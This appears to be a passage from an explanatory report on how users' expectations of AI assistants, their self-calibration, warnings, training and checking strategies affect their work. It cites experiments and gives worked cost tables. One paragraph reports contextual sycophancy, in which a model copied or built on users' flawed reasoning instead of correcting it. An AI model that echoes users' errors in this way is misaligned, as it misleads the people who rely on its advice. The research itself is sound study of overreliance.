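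A user who keeps an old version can also end up earning less than if she had learned the new one. In the example of 100 tasks, she earns 320 cents per hundred with the old version. If she switches, she earns 160 cents on the first hundred tasks while she learns the new errors, then 360 per hundred, so she catches up after 500 tasks. Someone who will use the assistant for years should therefore usually switch, but someone with a project to finish this month has good reason to keep the old version until it is done. If she can test both versions side by side before switching, she can avoid much of the initial loss.

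## Do more accurate expectations lead to better work?

In the example of the 100 tasks, a user earned 160 cents with an outdated mental model and 360 with an accurate one. These figures hold only if she acts on what she knows. In experiments, accurate information about an AI system has sometimes improved people's work, mainly when it showed them which answers to doubt and they could find the right answer themselves. General warnings and explanations of how a system works have helped less.

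### Telling people where a model fails

The most direct way to correct users' expectations is to tell them how often an AI is right about a particular kind of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers. Each worker either judged whether 30 hotel reviews were genuine, named what 30 satellite images showed, or identified 30 birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw those answers and, for the ten items where the AI was weak, a short description of its behavior.

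The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose its errors. It got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of the 10 weak ones. In the review task, the weak items were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two species of wren and two of woodpecker. A description might list the model as 20% accurate on one of these types of item, or as confusing two species 80% of the time. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was actually 73% accurate.

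People with the AI's answers and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews (confidence interval 6 to 22) and 8 points on birds (0 to 16). They did not do significantly better on satellite images, which people working alone already classified with about 90% accuracy. But the descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with seeing only the AI's answers, which is the comparison that isolates their effect. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

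The description's clearest benefit was helping people correct the AI's failures on woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they trusted the AI. Those who also saw the description avoided this drop.

The descriptions may also have led people to rely on the AI more where it was strong. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI's answers beat people working alone by about 14 points, and people who also had the descriptions beat those working alone by about 21. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that once people know an AI's errors are confined to a few places, it seems more dependable everywhere else. That is plausible, but the difference between 14 and 21 points could be due to chance, and people who saw the descriptions didn't rate the AI as any more trustworthy or helpful.

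On the weak reviews, the descriptions made no detectable difference. The researchers think people didn't know whether to override the AI. But those with the descriptions could have worked this out without knowing anything about fake reviews. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it on all the weak ones would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. Accepting every answer would have given 73%, and even people with the descriptions averaged less than that.

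Similar descriptions might help users of language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes plain reports of expected behaviour, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update. But an assistant handles far more kinds of task than a bird classifier. Its errors also may not fall into groups that anyone can describe, and most of GPT-4o's errors in school mathematics did not.

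### Knowing one's own ability

A user who knows exactly how accurate an assistant is can still misuse it if she misjudges her own accuracy. Suppose the assistant answers a certain kind of question correctly 75% of the time. If she would be right 60% of the time but thinks she would be right 80% of the time, she will ignore the assistant and get 15 fewer right answers per hundred than if she had followed it. If she would be right 85% of the time but thinks she would be right only 70% of the time, she will defer to the assistant and get 10 fewer than if she had answered on her own.

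In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024, published in *Management Science* in 2026), Caplin, Deming and colleagues measured how much accurate expectations matter. They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. For half the photographs, 493 participants also saw an estimate from an age-recognition AI, while the other 239 never saw one. The researchers told participants with the AI that it was better than the average person but worse than the best, and gave nobody feedback.

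They measured each participant's ability as the share of right answers without the AI. Calibration was

*C* = −|average confidence − share of right answers|

where confidence is the probability that a participant gave to the answer she chose. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 65% of the time scores −0.10. A perfect score is 0.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of 65.5%. People one standard deviation lower in ability gained about 2.2 points more. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated about their own ability gained about 1.4 points more. Low-ability people who knew their ability was low gained nearly 10 points, while able people who misjudged themselves gained about 3. Calibration made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people who worked without the AI, which suggests that it helped people use advice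 and wasn't just a sign of care or intelligence.

Most participants were overconfident. Among people working alone, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. The more confident participants lost the most on photographs the AI got right, and the less confident lost the most on those it got wrong. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, yet 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

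Caplin and colleagues also projected what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The gap in accuracy between participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. Perfect calibration would cut it to 2.3, because the less able participants also tended to judge themselves least accurately. But the researchers didn't test this by training people to judge themselves better, and people who already do so may differ in other ways that affect how they use advice.

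The pattern also appears among experts, though the effects are much smaller. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also co-wrote the earlier study, analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by half a percentage point more. By these estimates, less accurate but well-calibrated radiologists gained about 1.7 points, and accurate but poorly calibrated ones became slightly worse. The link is fragile, since it was no longer significant when Martin used a finer measure that compared confidence with accuracy within ten bands.

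Better evidence would come from improving people's calibration and seeing whether their work improves. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports such an experiment, though not with a language model. The researchers helped one group of participants calibrate their confidence. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. Unlike the comparison group, they ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. But their own first answers were already 78% right, so better use of the AI explains only part of the result. In INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), Martin points to earlier research in which even short training improved calibration.

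### Better understanding and more spelling mistakes

In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who watched the longer video, which explained how the assistant worked, understood the assistant better but oversaw it less well. They scored 6.1 out of 7 on a quiz about it, compared with 5.2 for the others, but their letters contained more errors.

Apart from the spelling, the two groups' letters were about equally good. Two of the researchers rated them from 1 to 5 for relevance, flow and tone, and both groups averaged around 4 on all three.

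Neither group accepted suggestions blindly. Two of every five suggestions were flawed, so people choosing at random would have had flaws in about 40% of the suggestions they accepted. The actual figures were 15% for the group that watched the shorter video and 23% for the group that watched the longer one, or about two and three flawed suggestions in a 300-word letter. The gap between 15% and 23% could be due to chance (p = 0.084), and so could the difference in flawed suggestions per word after adjusting for native language (p = 0.073).

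All the participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes. In interviews, they said they chose suggestions that sounded like them and fitted the sentence. A user can know that two suggestions in five contain an error and still miss the error in front of her while she is thinking about what to write next. Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on showing the quality of suggestions and prompting users to reflect, rather than on explaining the system in more depth. Presentation can matter too, as in the game where fewer people handed every problem to the AI when it was presented as a black box.

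### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

Many assistants carry a warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. For each of three made-up patients, students chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

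The warning had no detectable effect on reliance, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.46 to 2.59) is wide enough to allow a real effect in either direction. The trial couldn't show whether the warning improved results, because the researchers had deliberately made the cases ambiguous. These students were already rejecting most of the advice, and a warning might have more effect on people who accept nearly all of it.

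Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and point out that most studies measure only reliance. One intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

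More specific signals seem to work better. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when they see sources or notice an inconsistency, but that explanations alone make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without making it easier to check the way a source does. Blanchard and colleagues also see promise in describing where an AI fails, although they make the results of Cabrera and colleagues sound more uniform than they were.

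Highlighting the words a model is unsure about has also changed people's behaviour, but according to the review, few organisations are likely to show this highlighting in their own products. Displayed uncertainty has the same limits as other information. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped people estimate which of the model's answers were right, but did not improve their own answers. Gans argues that reliable signals of uncertainty are most valuable when users can easily avoid the tasks where a model is weak.

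### Training people to use language models

A study can show that training changes what people believe about AI without showing that they use it better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some of the 313 American participants played the part of a language model in training. They rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group rated theirs (55.2 against 51.4), but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The main effect was therefore on how people judged their own knowledge, and the experiments on calibration give some reason to distrust such judgments. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues took people's intentions to ask ChatGPT health questions as their main outcome, rather than the quality of their decisions.

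A workshop for students had a clearer effect on behaviour, leading them to rely on the model more sensibly. According to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who took it were about 16 percentage points less likely to accept prompts that the researchers suggested for a science task. When they accepted a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other students.

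In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who ranked the items worse on their own got worse advice, apparently because the model copied or built on their reasoning instead of correcting it. Training in prompt writing reduced this copying and improved the advice, but users' errors still spread into it. A user who knows only how good a model is on average may therefore expect too much of it on the subjects she understands least.

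Bad AI advice can mislead even people who have had long training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six made-up cases and could consult GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions some physicians received, and those physicians scored significantly lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether physicians without the course would have done even worse.

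Practice alone may make expectations less accurate. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. After using AI on two tasks, they misjudged the savings more and used AI more often. The developers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much time AI would save them, though on much harder work.

### When is it better to check everything?

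A user who can't predict errors well may be better off checking every output. This depends on how long a check takes, how much harm an uncaught error does, and how many errors are in the outputs the user would otherwise accept unchecked.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies to customers and ten contain a mistake. The user relies on her mental model of the assistant to choose 30 replies to check. Those 30 include eight of the mistakes if her mental model is good and six if it is only fair. The table shows the minutes lost to checks and uncaught mistakes, assuming that she finds every mistake in the replies she checks and that correcting them takes no extra time.

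| Time per check | Cost of an uncaught mistake | Check nothing | Check everything | Check 30, good mental model | Check 30, fair mental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 300 | 100 | 90 | 150 |
| 1 minute | 120 minutes | 1,200 | 100 | 270 | 510 |
| 10 minutes | 120 minutes | 1,200 | 1,000 | 540 | 780 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 300 | 1,000 | 360 | 420 |

Checking everything beats prediction when

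*c* < *e* · *L*

where *c* is the cost of a check, *L* is the cost of an uncaught mistake, and *e* is the error rate among the replies she would leave unchecked. With the good mental model, two of the 70 unchecked replies are wrong, so *e* is about 2.9%. At 30 minutes per mistake, checking one of these replies saves an average of 0.86 minutes, slightly less than the minute it takes. At 120 minutes per mistake it saves 3.4 minutes, so she should check them all.

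When checks are quick and mistakes waste a lot of time, even a good mental model doesn't help a user decide what to check. Prediction is most useful when both take a lot of time, as in the third row, where checking selectively takes little more than half as long as checking everything. A user with very varied work may not reach that accuracy, because even Gans's ideal learner can need many checks.

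More accurate expectations help only if they change what the user does. Suppose a user thinks an assistant gets two replies in a hundred wrong, when it gets ten wrong, and she can't tell which without checking. If she loses 120 minutes to each mistake she misses and a check takes one minute, she will check every reply, just as she would if she knew the true error rate. If she loses only 30 minutes to each missed mistake, she will stop checking and lose 300 minutes per hundred replies, when checking them all would have taken 100.

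Two papers model such mistaken beliefs mathematically. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who puts the AI's success rate at 70% when it is 65% may rely on it too much. One who puts it at 60% does more work by hand, which loses some of the AI's benefits but prevents some harmful delegation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that correcting a worker's beliefs helps her most when they are badly wrong and the AI is moderately capable. The correction hardly matters to her when the AI is very weak or very strong. Her employer benefits most reliably from correcting workers who overrate the AI, and may then gain more from doing so than from paying for a larger model.

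If a one-minute check catches only half the mistakes and each missed mistake loses the user 120 minutes, checking every reply takes 700 minutes in total instead of 100, because five wrong replies still go out. That is better than the 1,200 minutes lost by checking nothing, but a user in this position would gain more from checking in a better way, such as comparing each reply with the company's written policy, than from knowing better which replies to check.
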